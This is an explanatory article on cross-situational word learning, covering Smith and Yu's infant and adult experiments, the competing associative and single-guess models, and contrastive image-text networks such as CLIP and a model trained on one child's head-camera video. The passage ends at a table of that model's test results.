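# Linda Smith and Chen Yu's studies of cross-situational word learning, and their comparison with image-text AI models

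## What did Smith and Yu show about how infants learn words?

Cross-situational word learning means working out what a word names by combining evidence from several scenes. Chen Yu and Linda Smith, psychologists at Indiana University, tested the idea with adults in 2007 and with infants of 12 and 14 months in 2008. Both groups heard made-up words while looking at unfamiliar objects, and nothing in any single scene showed which word went with which object. Both groups still learned something about the pairings. Later researchers have compared this kind of learning with the training of AI models that match images with text, though the experiments did not involve AI.

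### Quine's problem

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a stranger who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" and point at a scene with a rabbit in it. The word might name the rabbit, its ears, the grass or a tree. The thing a word names is its referent, and this problem is called referential uncertainty. Even a child who sees the scene as separate objects, and who expects words to name objects, cannot tell from one hearing which object the speaker means. Smith and Yu (2008) put infants in the stranger's position in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*.

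For about thirty years before that, most research had focused on how children resolve the uncertainty the first time they hear a word. Psychologists found that children draw on social cues from the speaker, the grammar of the sentence, habits of attention, and assumptions, such as that each object has one name. By age two, children can use these to match a new name to the right object in a single encounter, which is called fast mapping.

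Smith and Yu doubted that fast mapping fully explained how infants learn words. Everyday scenes are messier than the laboratory scenes in which children show fast mapping, and parents direct some 300 to 400 utterances an hour at their children. Infants also understand a fair number of words by their first birthday, yet many studies find that children as old as 18 months have difficulty inferring which object a speaker means by a new word.

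Their alternative is that infants learn words by combining evidence from several scenes. Suppose an infant hears "bat" and "ball" while a bat and a ball are in view. The infant can't tell from this scene which word goes with which object. Later the infant hears "ball" and "dog" in front of a ball and a dog. The infant has now heard "ball" twice with a ball in view, but only once with a bat in view and once with a dog. An infant who remembers the earlier scene and notices that the bat is missing from the later one can work out that "ball" refers to the ball. With many words, there are more pairings to keep track of, and in 2006, when Yu and Smith submitted their first paper on the subject, nobody had shown that even adults could do it.

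### The adult experiments

In *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (2007), Yu and Smith gave 38 students 18 word-object pairs to learn at a time. The words were computer-generated nonsense, and the objects were pictures of uncommon things, such as a facial sauna. In the easiest condition, students saw two objects and heard two words per slide; in the other conditions, they got three or four of each. Every pair appeared six times, and training took under six minutes. The students then heard one word at a time and chose among four pictures, so guessing would have averaged 4.5 correct answers out of 18.

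The participants averaged more than 16 correct answers with two objects per slide, more than 13 with three, and almost 10 with four. A single four-object slide allows 16 possible pairings of words and objects. Before the test, many had told the experimenters they were sure they had learned nothing.

A second experiment, with another 28 students and four objects on every slide, varied the length of the list. The students learned an average of 9.5 pairs from a list of 18, but only 5.1 or 5.5 from lists of nine, although the short lists repeated each pair more often. Yu and Smith suggest that a bigger vocabulary may be easier for a statistical learner because, with more objects, any particular wrong object appears less often with a given word. But the students learned 53% of the long list and 57% and 61% of the short ones, with no reliable difference, so it is safer to conclude that doubling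 the list had little effect on the proportion they learned.

### The infant experiment

The 2008 study tested infants by measuring their looking, because one-year-olds cannot take a multiple-choice test. It included 28 infants aged about 12 months and 27 aged about 14 months. Each sat on the mother's lap in front of a large screen, and the mother kept her eyes shut so that she could not influence the child. The six words were *bosa*, *gasser*, *manu*, *colat*, *kaki* and *regli*, and each named a brightly coloured drawing of an unfamiliar shape.

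The infants saw 30 four-second training slides. Each slide showed two shapes while a loudspeaker played the word for each shape once, in an order unrelated to which shape was on the left. A Sesame Street character appeared every few slides to regain the infants' attention. The training lasted less than four minutes in total.

The infants saw thirty slides with two words each, so each of the six words came up on ten slides. The word's own object was there all ten times, along with one wrong object per slide, so each of the five other objects appeared with the word twice on average. (The paper specifies only that each wrong pairing occurred at least once.) A perfect record for *bosa* would therefore show it ten times with its own shape and about twice with each of the others. Only a learner who combines evidence across slides can use this difference, because on any single slide both shapes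 are equally likely matches.

The infants then completed twelve eight-second test trials, two for each word. In each trial, the loudspeaker repeated one word four times while the screen showed its object, the target, beside a wrong object, the foil. The foils came from the training set, so the infants had seen them as often as the targets. Each shape served twice as target and twice as foil, so neither familiarity nor a liking for one shape could produce an overall preference for the targets.

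The infants looked significantly longer at the targets (F(1, 54) = 35.32, p < .001). The preference was reliable in each age group, and 46 of the 55 infants showed it on average. At each age, it was reliable for four of the six words. Smith and Yu could not say why it was not reliable for the other two, since half the infants at each age had learned different pairings. The older infants' preference was somewhat larger, but the difference between the ages was not significant.

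The infants' looking preference shows that they had carried information from one slide to another, because no single slide showed which object a word named. But an infant could favour the target after linking the word to it only slightly more strongly than to the foil. Smith and Yu acknowledge that the infants may have learned only correct associations that were stronger than the wrong ones, and that the data cannot distinguish this from a set of definite guesses about meaning. The test also came straight after training and used the same drawings, so it doesn't show whether an infant would have applied *bosa* to a second object of the same kind, or remembered it the next day. In a 2014 review, *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, Smith, Suanda and Yu note that toddlers who have just matched a new name to a new object can fail to show that they know the match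 after as little as five minutes, although they relearn it more easily later.

### Which infants learn, and when

Three years later, Yu and Smith repeated the experiment with an eye tracker, using the same words and shapes (*What you learn is what you see*, 2011). Their sample was 18 infants aged 14 months, after they excluded another 14 for fussiness, inattention or too much movement. The infants looked at the targets for 3.25 seconds per test trial and at the foils for 2.67, so the targets received about 55% of their looking. The difference was reliable (t(17) = 5.26). Yu and Smith also report that infants learned four of the six words on average, but that figure deserves less weight. Their counts for individual infants average 3.5, and they counted a word as learned if the infant looked at the target any longer than at the foil, which would happen for about three of the six words if infants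 looked at random.

An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked during training. Yu and Smith divided the infants by their test results into 12 strong learners and 6 weak ones. Both groups had looked at the shapes for about three seconds of each four-second slide, but the weak learners made more fixations per slide (3.82, against 2.75 for strong learners), and their longest fixation was shorter (1.21 seconds, against 1.69). The groups' looking patterns were similar on the first few slides, began to differ after three to five slides, and differed most in the middle of training. Yu and Smith guessed that what an infant happened to learn early on affected where that infant looked next. Because there were only six weak learners and the groups were based on test results, the study cannot establish whether steady looking produces learning or results from it.

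In *Visual attention is not enough* (2013), Smith and Yu tried interfering with attention directly. They trained 48 infants, aged 12 and 14 months, on the same six words and six shapes as before. Each right pairing still occurred ten times and each wrong one exactly twice; only the order changed. The slides now came in blocks of five, in which one shape stayed in place while a different shape appeared beside it each time. In principle this should help, because only one word and one shape recur throughout the block, which should make the right pairing almost obvious.

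As a group, the infants showed no reliable learning. The 12-month-olds spent 43% of the test time on the target and 38% on the foil, and the 14-month-olds 39% and 33%. Those gaps of five and six percentage points are not much smaller than the reliable seven-point gap in the 2011 study, but they were not consistent from infant to infant. The null result therefore does not prove that reordering the slides eliminated the learning.

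The individual results support this. When Smith and Yu tested each infant's looking separately, 19 of the 48 looked reliably longer at the targets, compared with about one expected by chance. These 19 "learners" also had larger vocabularies, according to their parents. At 12 months they understood an average of 102 words, compared with 53 for the other infants, and at 14 months the averages were 181 and 107. This correlation is the best sign in these studies that the laboratory task is related to learning real words, though it could also reflect general differences in attention or memory.

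It is less clear why some infants learned and others did not. The changing shape attracted every infant's gaze, but this attraction weakened over the blocks only for the learners. Yet when Smith and Yu added up how long each infant had looked at each shape just after hearing each word, they found that both groups had gathered the same evidence. In the 2011 study, the learners had gathered better evidence. Hearing a word while looking at the right object may therefore be necessary for learning it, but it was not enough in this study. The original paper describes the difference in looking between the two groups as one of degree. The 2014 review by Smith and colleagues gives a simpler account, in which about half the infants looked only at the changing shape and failed to learn, while the others looked at both shapes and learned.

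Memory also limits this kind of learning. In *Memory constraints on infants' cross-situational statistical learning*, Vlach and Johnson (2013) presented 12 word-object pairs to 16 infants aged 16 months and 16 aged 20 months. Half the pairs appeared on six consecutive slides, and the other half appeared once in each of six blocks, 26 seconds apart. The 20-month-olds learned both kinds. The 16-month-olds learned the consecutive pairs but performed at chance on the spaced ones, although both age groups had looked at the spaced objects for similar lengths of time. Success on the spaced pairs was related to age but not reliably to vocabulary, so Vlach and Johnson point to memory as the explanation. A younger infant may take in each showing but fail to connect it with the last.

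The statistical evidence for that contrast is weak. The paper reports F(1, 30) = 4.083, p = .042, for the test of whether timing affected the two ages differently, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .052, just above the usual .05 threshold. The finding is plausible and fits much other work on infant memory, but it is based on 32 children.

It also seems to conflict with the 2008 study, in which infants two to four months younger than the 16-month-olds learned words from slides shown in random order. But the two studies' designs differ in several ways.

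| Study | Infants | Pairs | Slides with right object | Slides with each wrong object | Order | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Yu, 2008 | 55, at 12 and 14 months | 6 | 10 | 2 on average | Random | Longer looking at target at both ages |
| Yu and Smith, 2011 | 18, at 14 months | 6 | 10 | 2 on average | Random | Longer looking at target |
| Smith and Yu, 2013 | 48, at 12 and 14 months | 6 | 10 | 2 | Blocks of five with one shape repeated | No reliable difference |
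| Vlach and Johnson, 2013 | 32, at 16 and 20 months | 12 | 6 | 1 or 0 | Half in succession, half 26 seconds apart | 16 months: succession only; 20 months: both |

Vlach and Johnson's infants had twice as many pairs to learn as the 2008 infants, and saw each pair six times rather than ten. The evidence for each pair was no worse, since a word appeared with any given wrong object at most once, a ratio of six to one, compared with five to one in 2008. But the waits were longer. In the 2008 experiment a pair came up about every 18 seconds on average, sometimes on consecutive slides, while the spread-out pairs in the later study came up every 30 seconds and never sooner. An infant who forgets a pairing within half a minute could therefore succeed in the 2008 experiment but fail to learn the spread-out pairs. This would reconcile the results, but none of the experiments varies the number of pairs,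 the number of exposures and the gaps one at a time, so which matters most is still a guess.

### The wider record

Two papers give pooled figures for children in general. In *Quantifying the syntactic bootstrapping effect in verb learning* (2021), Cao and Lewis compared several ways of learning word meanings, using MetaLab, an open database of meta-analyses in developmental psychology. For cross-situational learning they report an effect of d = 0.53 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.79), which means children scored about half a standard deviation above chance. In *A synthesis of early cognitive and language development using (meta-)meta-analysis* (2023), Cao, Lewis and Frank report an effect of 0.67, from 48 effect sizes and 2,241 participants. Both figures are about half the size of the effect for mutual exclusivity, the tendency to take a new word as the name of a new object. Because both come from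 MetaLab, the second is not an independent check on the first.

They also provide little evidence about one-year-olds. The average age in the data behind the 2021 figure was 26 months, and Cao and colleagues found that a model in which the effect varies with age fitted somewhat better than one in which it stays constant. Cao and colleagues did not correct for publication bias, and they warn that meta-analyses often yield larger effects than big replication projects do.

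Most of the evidence for infants of 12 to 14 months comes from one laboratory. The 2014 review lists only one replication of the 2008 experiment, Yu and Smith's own 2011 study, and no direct replication by an independent group has turned up. The closest study in the review is a 2009 experiment by Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker, in which 18-month-olds learned both frequent and infrequent pairings of words and objects. That experiment supports the general ability in older infants but does not confirm the original result.

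Smith and colleagues concluded that gaps in the evidence prevented a confident answer about whether infants begin learning language this way. Words at home probably come in bursts, with a spoon named several times over breakfast and then not again for hours, and nobody had tested how infants combine evidence over such stretches. It was also unclear what infants see when a parent names something, and their view may be less cluttered than an adult's. In the 2008 experiment, the wrong objects appeared with a word at random, whereas at home spoons keep appearing with bowls and bibs. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may help, because seeing a bowl can remind an infant of a spoon and its name. In 2014 this was a proposal for future research that had not been tested in infants.

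## How could a learner turn repeated pairings into word meanings?

Smith and Yu acknowledged that their 2008 results fit two accounts of how the infants learned. In associative learning, an infant gradually builds links of different strengths between a word and all the objects seen with it. In hypothesis testing, an infant guesses what a word means and changes the guess when a later scene contradicts it. Researchers have since tried to tell the two apart with computer models and further experiments, mostly on adults.

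### Two learners and four slides

Smith and Yu's paper includes an example with four slides. Capital letters stand for words and small letters for objects. Each word names the object with the same letter, but the learners don't know this. The table shows what two imaginary learners know about word A. One counts every pairing of a word with an object. The other keeps a single guess for each word and has started with the wrong one.

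| Slide | Words | Objects | Learner who counts pairings | Learner with one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | b, a | a: 1, b: 1 | b |
| 2 | C, D | d, c | No change | b |
| 3 | E, F | e, f | No change | b |
| 4 | G, A | g, a | a: 2, b: 1, g: 1 | b ruled out; picks g or a at random |

After slide 1, the counting learner has a tie between a and b for A. Slide 4 breaks the tie, because a is there again and b is not. A single-guess learner who guessed b on slide 1 also learns from slide 4 that b was wrong, but has no record that a was on slide 1, so a and g look equally good. Half of the single-guess learners would have guessed a on slide 1 and kept it, and half of the rest would switch to a on slide 4. Three-quarters of them would be right about A by the end, compared with all of the counting learners.

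The gap between the two kinds of learner closes with more slides. No slide contradicts a right guess, because the right object is always in view. A wrong guess usually fails the next time the word comes up, and the learner then has an even chance of guessing right. Each word in the 2008 experiment came up on ten slides, so an infant who kept one guess per word and never forgot it would almost certainly have learned all six words. A test at the end of training therefore could not show which kind of learner the infants were.

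Researchers have built programs of both kinds. Bhat, Spencer and Samuelson (2022), in *Word-Object Learning via Visual Exploration in Space (WOLVES)*, list 19 models of cross-situational learning. One of the earliest, by Jeffrey Siskind in 1996, used fixed rules to narrow down each word's possible meanings. It could learn from artificial sentences, but it could not revise a word after classing it as learned. A 2010 model by Fazly, Alishahi and Stevenson instead kept a running probability for every word-object pair. It developed a bias toward one name per object, although its makers had not built that bias in.

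Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) objected that models of this sort treat the speaker's intentions as noise to average out. Their own model, published in 2009, jointly infers what the speaker is trying to refer to in each scene and which words name which objects, so a good guess about either one improves the other. But the model processes all the scenes at once, so it cannot explain why their order matters to people.

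### An associative model in detail

Pure counting asks a lot of a learner, who is unlikely to attend equally to all 16 pairings on a four-object slide. Kachergis, Yu and Shiffrin (2012), in *An associative model of adaptive inference for learning word–referent mappings*, proposed that learners have a limited amount of attention for each slide, and that what they already know determines how they divide it. After each slide, the model updates the strength of every pairing on it:

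new M(w,o) = α · M(w,o) + χ · [e^(λ(H(w) + H(o))) · M(w,o)] / [the sum of e^(λ(H(w) + H(o))) · M(w,o) over all pairings on the slide]

The symbols have these meanings:

- M(w,o) is the strength of the link between word w and object o. New links start at 0.01.
- α is the fraction of a link's strength that survives from one slide to the next. Links between words and objects that are not on the slide simply fade by this amount.
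- χ is the total amount of new strength, which the pairings on the slide share. The division ensures that their shares add up to χ.
- H(w) is the entropy of the word, a measure of how uncertain its meaning is. It is zero if all the word's strength lies on one object and highest if the strength is spread evenly over all of them. The formula is H(w) = −Σ p · log p, where p is the share of the word's total strength that lies on each object. H(o) is the same measure for an object and its possible names.
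- λ sets how much uncertainty counts relative to existing strength.

A pairing can receive a large share of χ if it is already strong, which makes M(w,o) large, or if its word and object are both uncertain, which makes the exponential term large.

Slide 4 of the example shows both effects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the link between A and a has a strength of 0.07, while the other three links on the slide have 0.01. Suppose also that the brand-new word G and object g each triple the weight of their links because they are uncertain. A–a then has a weight of 0.07, A–g and G–a have 0.03 each, and G–g has 0.01 × 3 × 3 = 0.09. Out of a total of 0.22, G–g gets 41% of the new strength, A–a gets 32%, and the two wrong pairings get 14% each. The model has begun to link the new word to the new object, although G has appeared with g exactly as often as with a.

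Kachergis and colleagues tested the idea on 96 students. The students first learned six word-object pairs. Then each old pair kept appearing with the same new pair, so co-occurrence alone could not show whether the new word named the new object or the old one. In the test, the students chose among 11 pictures, so guessing would have been right 9% of the time. When the new pairs had appeared three times, students matched old words to old objects and new words to new ones 71% of the time, and linked words to objects across the two sets 15% of the time. After nine appearances, they made those cross-set links 34% of the time. The students seem to have started by assuming one name per object and then relaxed that assumption as contrary evidence built up.

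The model reproduces this pattern. New items attract most of the attention at first, and as they become familiar, the links across the sets begin to strengthen. The close fit gives the model only limited support, though. Kachergis and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of three groups of students, with values of χ from 0.20 to 3.01, and a version without the preference for familiar pairings fitted these data about as well. They kept that preference because they needed it to explain the effects of word frequency in earlier experiments.

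### Evidence for a single guess

Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) argued in *Propose but verify* that adults do something much simpler. In their account, a learner makes one guess about a word's meaning and remembers only that guess. If the guessed object is there when the word next comes up, the learner becomes more confident in the guess. If not, the learner drops it and picks again from the objects in view.

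To test this, they asked 15 students to click on an object every time they heard a word, rather than only at the end. Each of the 12 nonsense words came up five times, each time with five photographs on the screen. If *zud* meant "bear", one of the five always showed a bear, though it was a different photograph each time, and no other kind of object appeared with *zud* more than twice.

The students' accuracy rose over the five rounds. This could mean that they were slowly accumulating evidence, but a group's average can also rise smoothly when each person tracks only one referent per word, as Yurovsky and Frank (2015) point out. So Trueswell and colleagues looked at what each student did after a right or a wrong guess. Students who had been right about a word did better than chance the next time they heard it. Those who had been wrong chose correctly 20% of the time, the rate expected from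 guessing among five pictures, even though the right object had been in front of them both times. They didn't look at it more than at the other pictures either. In two further experiments, the researchers cut some slides to two pictures, so that a student who guessed wrong had only one other object to remember, and they came to the same conclusion.

Asking people for a guess on every slide may encourage them to settle on one. Medina and colleagues checked for this in a related experiment by having some participants answer only in the second half, and found no difference. Chance performance is also weak evidence that people remember nothing, because a faint memory of a rejected object might not change their choice but could show up in a more sensitive test.

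### Evidence for several candidates

*Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (Roembke and McMurray, 2025) describes two later experiments with adults that found such memories. In 2014 Daniel Yurovsky and colleagues trained adults on a set of words and picked out those on which the adults still performed at chance. In a second session, they mixed these words with new ones. The new words were easier to learn when they appeared alongside the earlier words, so the adults must have kept partial knowledge of words they seemed not to know.

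In a 2016 experiment, Roembke and McMurray tracked adults' eye movements as they learned eight words. Each word always appeared with its own object. One wrong object accompanied the word on 60% of trials, another on 40%, and unrelated objects on about 20%. The adults looked more at the 60% object than at an unrelated one, even when they clicked on the right object. Someone who remembered only the correct meaning of each word would have no reason to do this.

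The 2025 study examined how such wrong links disappear. Adults first saw each word with two objects, then learned the right one with feedback. Weak wrong links faded quickly, but when the wrong link was stronger, people still looked at the wrong object after they had stopped making mistakes.

The evidence from children points more towards single guesses. A 2016 study by Woodard and colleagues, reported by Bhat and colleagues, found that two- and three-year-olds kept one meaning per word. Wang, Luo and Li reached the same conclusion for older children when the referent was clear, in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning*. A 2014 study by Suanda and colleagues found that children learned a word better when a given wrong object appeared with it less often. That fits gradual accumulation, but also propose-but-verify, since a wrong guess survives longer when the same wrong object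 keeps appearing. None of these experiments tested one-year-olds, who cannot click or point on request.

### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

Many researchers now think learners combine gradual association with explicit guessing. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that learning is gradual and associative at its core, but that explicit guesses affect what people attend to and therefore which links they form. In one study, for instance, adults learned some words without trying to, but learned more when told to study them. Yurovsky and Frank's model has a setting for how narrowly a learner focuses on one candidate. At one extreme it behaves like propose-but-verify, and at the other it spreads attention over everything in view. The model matched people's behaviour best at a setting between the two.

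In their 2012 paper *Modeling Cross-Situational Word–Referent Learning*, Yu and Smith had already questioned the contrast between counting and guessing models. Any working model needs a way to select what to take in from a slide, store it, and choose an answer at the test. The debate was about storage, but changes to the other two parts could make the models behave alike. A simple counting model that took in two or three pairings per slide did about as well as a guessing model that took in one.

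The guessing model's results also depended heavily on which pairings it selected. With 18 words to learn and four on each slide, it learned 62% of them when it gave priority to words for which it already had guesses, but 38% when it gave priority to new words, because it then rarely got to check a guess. The counting model learned 39%. A counting model that reports only the strongest link for each word also, in effect, produces a list of guesses. Yu and Smith could match either model to the adults' scores in almost any single condition by adjusting how many pairings it took in.

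Final scores therefore can't show how people learned the words. Experiments also have to measure what people notice and remember as they learn, as Trueswell and colleagues did with clicks and Roembke and McMurray did with eye movements. The looks at the 60% object are the hardest of these results to reconcile with the strict form of propose-but-verify. They don't show that people store every pairing, since someone could remember a few candidates while acting on only one.

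### Everyday scenes

Another objection is that laboratory studies make cross-situational learning look easier than it is. In a kitchen or a playroom, hundreds of things are in view, and parents often talk about things that are not there. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) showed adults 40-second silent clips of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months. A beep marked when the parent said a certain word, and the adults had to guess it. The clips covered 24 common nouns and 24 common verbs. For 90% of the clips, fewer than a third of viewers guessed correctly. At least half guessed correctly for only 7% of the clips, and those were all for nouns that name whole objects, such as "ball" and "horse".

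A second experiment replaced the beeps with nonsense words, so that viewers could combine evidence from five clips of the same word. Viewers who saw one clear clip followed by four unclear ones did best: 66% were right after the first clip and 37% were right at the end. Only 9% of those who saw the clear clip third and 10% of those who saw it last were right at the end, although they had seen the same amount of evidence. Viewers who saw five unclear clips did not improve. A third experiment inserted a break of one to three days before the clear clip. When that clip came last, 47% of viewers guessed it correctly, compared with 22% without a break, apparently because they had forgotten their earlier wrong guesses.

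Medina and colleagues took this as evidence that people keep one guess and that a wrong guess interferes with later learning. The effect of order counts against the idea that learners simply add up all the evidence, but it counts less against the model of Kachergis and colleagues, in which early links determine where attention goes next. The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a clip contains some information if a fifth of viewers can pick the right word out of everything a parent might say, even if these viewers failed to combine that information across clips.

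The clips also showed parent and child from the outside. Trueswell and colleagues acknowledge that what stands out to someone watching a video may not be what stands out to the child in it. Yurovsky, Smith and Yu replied in 2013 with *Statistical word learning at scale: the baby's view is better*, which used scenes filmed from the child's viewpoint. If they are right, the older clips exaggerate the uncertainty that infants face. But adults also kept a single guess when Trueswell and colleagues showed them plain photographs on a screen, so the camera angle cannot explain that result.

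### From looking to learning

Most models start with a complete list of the words and objects on a slide, as if the learner took them all in at once. Infants look at one object and then another. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, the infants who learned more made fewer, longer looks. WOLVES, a model by Bhat and colleagues, simulates this looking moment by moment.

Suppose the model receives the word *dax* while a red object is on the left and a blue one is on the right. The objects compete for its attention, which can settle on only one place at a time, and random fluctuations may tip it to the right. While attention stays there, activity for blue coincides with activity for *dax*, and the model stores a trace that links them. When *dax* comes up again, the trace revives the activity for blue and pulls attention towards the blue object, so earlier learning affects what the model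 attends to and learns next.

Bhat and colleagues used WOLVES to simulate 12 studies of infants, children and adults, and explained differences between ages mainly by changes in memory. They compared it with the Kachergis model and with a 2017 model by Stevens and colleagues that combines guesses with graded links. WOLVES accounted for 132 measurements, compared with 69 for the other models, and had smaller errors in 12 of 17 conditions. It also predicted three further experiments more accurately. But the Kachergis model did better on two standard scores that penalise complexity, so part of WOLVES's advantage may come from having more adjustable parameters. A stronger argument for WOLVES is that it also accounts for infants' looking, which the other two models don't cover.

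WOLVES still receives each word as a ready-made unit and each object as a few features, such as a colour and a position. Most of the other models in Bhat and colleagues' list receive only a researcher-supplied symbol for each object, though some, such as a 2019 model by Bassani and Araujo, take in images of objects. When a researcher gives a model the symbol for "ball", the researcher has already classed the ball on the carpet and the ball half hidden under a chair as the same kind of thing. An infant or a neural network trained on images has to learn this from visual input.

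## How does contrastive image-text training learn words from a child's recordings?

In contrastive training, a program learns to tell which piece of text came with which image, and in doing so it can learn what some of the words name. Researchers don't have to list the objects in the images beforehand. Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake, cognitive scientists then both at New York University, used this method to test whether cross-situational learning could work on video from a child's head camera.

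### One step of training

The method needs two encoders, which are neural networks that turn their input into a list of numbers, or embedding. One encoder takes images and the other takes text. Both produce lists of the same length, so a program can calculate how similar any image is to any text. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of N images, each with the text that came with it.
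2. The encoders turn the N images and N texts into embeddings.
3. The program compares every image with every text. Of these N × N comparisons, N are matches and the rest are mismatches.
4. It calculates a loss, a number that is low when the matches score higher than the mismatches, and adjusts the encoders slightly to reduce it.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the loss for matching images to texts as:

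L(image) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ e^(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

Here vᵢ is the embedding of image i, uᵢ is the embedding of its own text, and uⱼ is the embedding of each text in the batch in turn. The product vᵢ·uⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j. The temperature τ, which Vong and Lake set to 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i. A second loss matches texts to images in the same way, and the full loss is the average of the two.

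Suppose a batch has two pairs: a photo of a dog with the text "a dog", and a photo of a ball with "a ball". Before training, all four comparisons might have the same score. The model then gives each text a probability of one half, and the loss is −ln(0.5) = 0.693. Suppose that after some training both matches score 2 and both mismatches score 1, where a score is the similarity divided by τ. The probability of the right text is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.731, and the loss falls to −ln(0.731) = 0.313. With τ at 0.07, those scores correspond to similarities of only 0.14 and 0.07. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

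### CLIP

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Their contribution was to scale up training with an existing loss, which they trace to work from 2016 and 2018 and to a 2020 system for medical images. They trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768, so the model had to pick out each image's text from among 32,767 wrong ones. They had first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but switching to the easier task of picking the right caption made learning about four times as efficient.

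CLIP can classify a photo by comparing it with the names of possible categories. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, it matched the accuracy of an older classifier, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photos that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Contrastive training is still widely used. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Vong and Lake call it "a standard approach to training vision-language models". Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, describe the growing use of CLIP and a later model, SigLIP, as general-purpose feature extractors, which supply embeddings for other tasks, such as searching for images that fit a description.

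### How pairs of images and texts lead to word meanings

As in Smith and Yu's experiments, no single training pair shows which word names which thing. Suppose a video frame shows a bucket on a beach, and the parent says "There's the bucket". In Vong and Lake's simplest model, the embedding of an utterance is the average of the embeddings of its words, so training on this pair pulls "there's", "the" and "bucket" equally towards the frame. But "bucket" comes mainly with frames that show buckets, while "the" also comes with thousands that don't, and appears in many of the mismatched texts that training pushes away from bucket frames. Over many batches, the embedding of "bucket" should therefore move closer to images of buckets than the embedding of "the" does.

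What the loss rewards is a ratio. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states that the scores that minimise the loss are:

score(image, text) = log [ p(image, text) / (p(image) · p(text)) ] + a constant

The top of the fraction is how often the image and text occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were independent. Uchiyama and colleagues derive an equivalent result for CLIP and SigLIP.

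The 2008 infant experiment illustrates this. Each word and each object appeared on 10 of the 30 slides. If words and objects had been independent, a given word and object would have appeared together on a third of a third of the slides, or about 3.3. A word and its own object appeared together on 10 slides, 3 times the expected number. A word and a given wrong object appeared together on 2 slides on average, 0.6 times the expected number. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −0.51, so the ideal score would be 1.61 higher for the right object than for a wrong one.

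This is an illustration, not a simulation of the experiment. It treats each word and each object as a separate item, whereas contrastive training compares whole images with whole texts. It also gives the best possible scores, which neither a network nor an infant would necessarily reach after 30 slides.

Simple counts would pick out the right objects here too, because all the words were equally common, but at home some words are more common than others. Suppose a child hears "look" in half of all utterances, whether or not a ball is in view, and hears "ball" in 1% of all utterances but in 20% of those with a ball in view. A learner who chose the word heard most often with balls would choose "look". But the ratio of a word's frequency when a ball is in view to its overall frequency is 20 for "ball" and only 1 for "look".

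Unlike the associative models described earlier, a contrastive network also computes the strength of a link from how close a word's embedding is to an image's, rather than storing a list of link strengths. A new picture of a ball can therefore be close to "ball" if the image encoder places it near pictures of balls from training.

### Tests on laboratory tasks

Vong and Lake set out to model cross-situational learning from images in *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs* (2020). In *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks* (2022), they raised the possibility that networks trained on images and text are "effectively performing large-scale cross-situational word learning". They tested two small networks on seven findings from word-learning research.

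These networks used a different contrastive loss from CLIP's. For each slide, the program drew an earlier slide from memory and adjusted the network once. The loss reached zero only if the current words and objects scored at least 1 point higher together than when mixed with those of the earlier slide, so each adjustment pushed the network towards that gap. In most of the tests, the image encoder had already been trained on ordinary labelled photos, as a rough stand-in for a participant's visual experience. The networks received each slide only once in these tests, as people do.

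Vong and Lake concluded that the networks reproduced four of the seven findings. The networks did about as well as the students on the design of Yu and Smith's 2007 experiment when slides showed three or four objects, and slightly worse when they showed two. They retained a word after a single clear example, unless that example came at the very start of training. They also recognised objects of similar shape in other colours or textures almost as well as the originals, after one example of each object. A network whose image encoder started untrained learned the names of handwritten digits, though from far more examples and in ten passes through the data.

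The three failures involved mutual exclusivity. In one test, a new word came with a new object and a familiar one. One network chose the new object 75% of the time, but this preference was not consistent across training settings, and the other network had no preference. The networks also failed on the experiment by Kachergis and colleagues, in which students mostly matched a new word to the new object even though a familiar object had appeared with the word just as often. After three showings, one network linked the new word equally strongly to both objects, and the other learned all the possible links. Unlike the Kachergis model, the networks had no built-in preference for linking uncertain words to uncertain objects.

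In the last of the three, some words were much more common than others. Among words they had heard equally often, people had learned about twice as many under these conditions as when all words were equally common. They may have used the common words they already knew to rule out objects. The networks showed no such benefit. Vong and Lake point out that their two networks were minimal versions of the approach, so other contrastive models may not fail in the same ways.

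### A model trained on one child's recordings

Researchers next replaced the laboratory slides with recordings of a child's everyday experience. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) published SAYCam, a collection of videos from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from one of the children, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours.

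They called their model CVCL, for Child's View for Contrastive Learning, and described it as a form of cross-situational, associative learning. Its image encoder first learned from the child's video alone, without words or labels. Contrastive training then adjusted only the encoder's last layer and the word embeddings.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four images, and took the image whose embedding was most similar to the word's as its answer. Guessing would score 25%. One version of the test used frames from the child's videos in 22 categories, such as "ball", "crib" and "sand". Another used photographs the model had never seen, showing objects from 64 categories on white backgrounds.

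| Model | Child's video frames, 22 categories | New images, 64 categories |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL trained on shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
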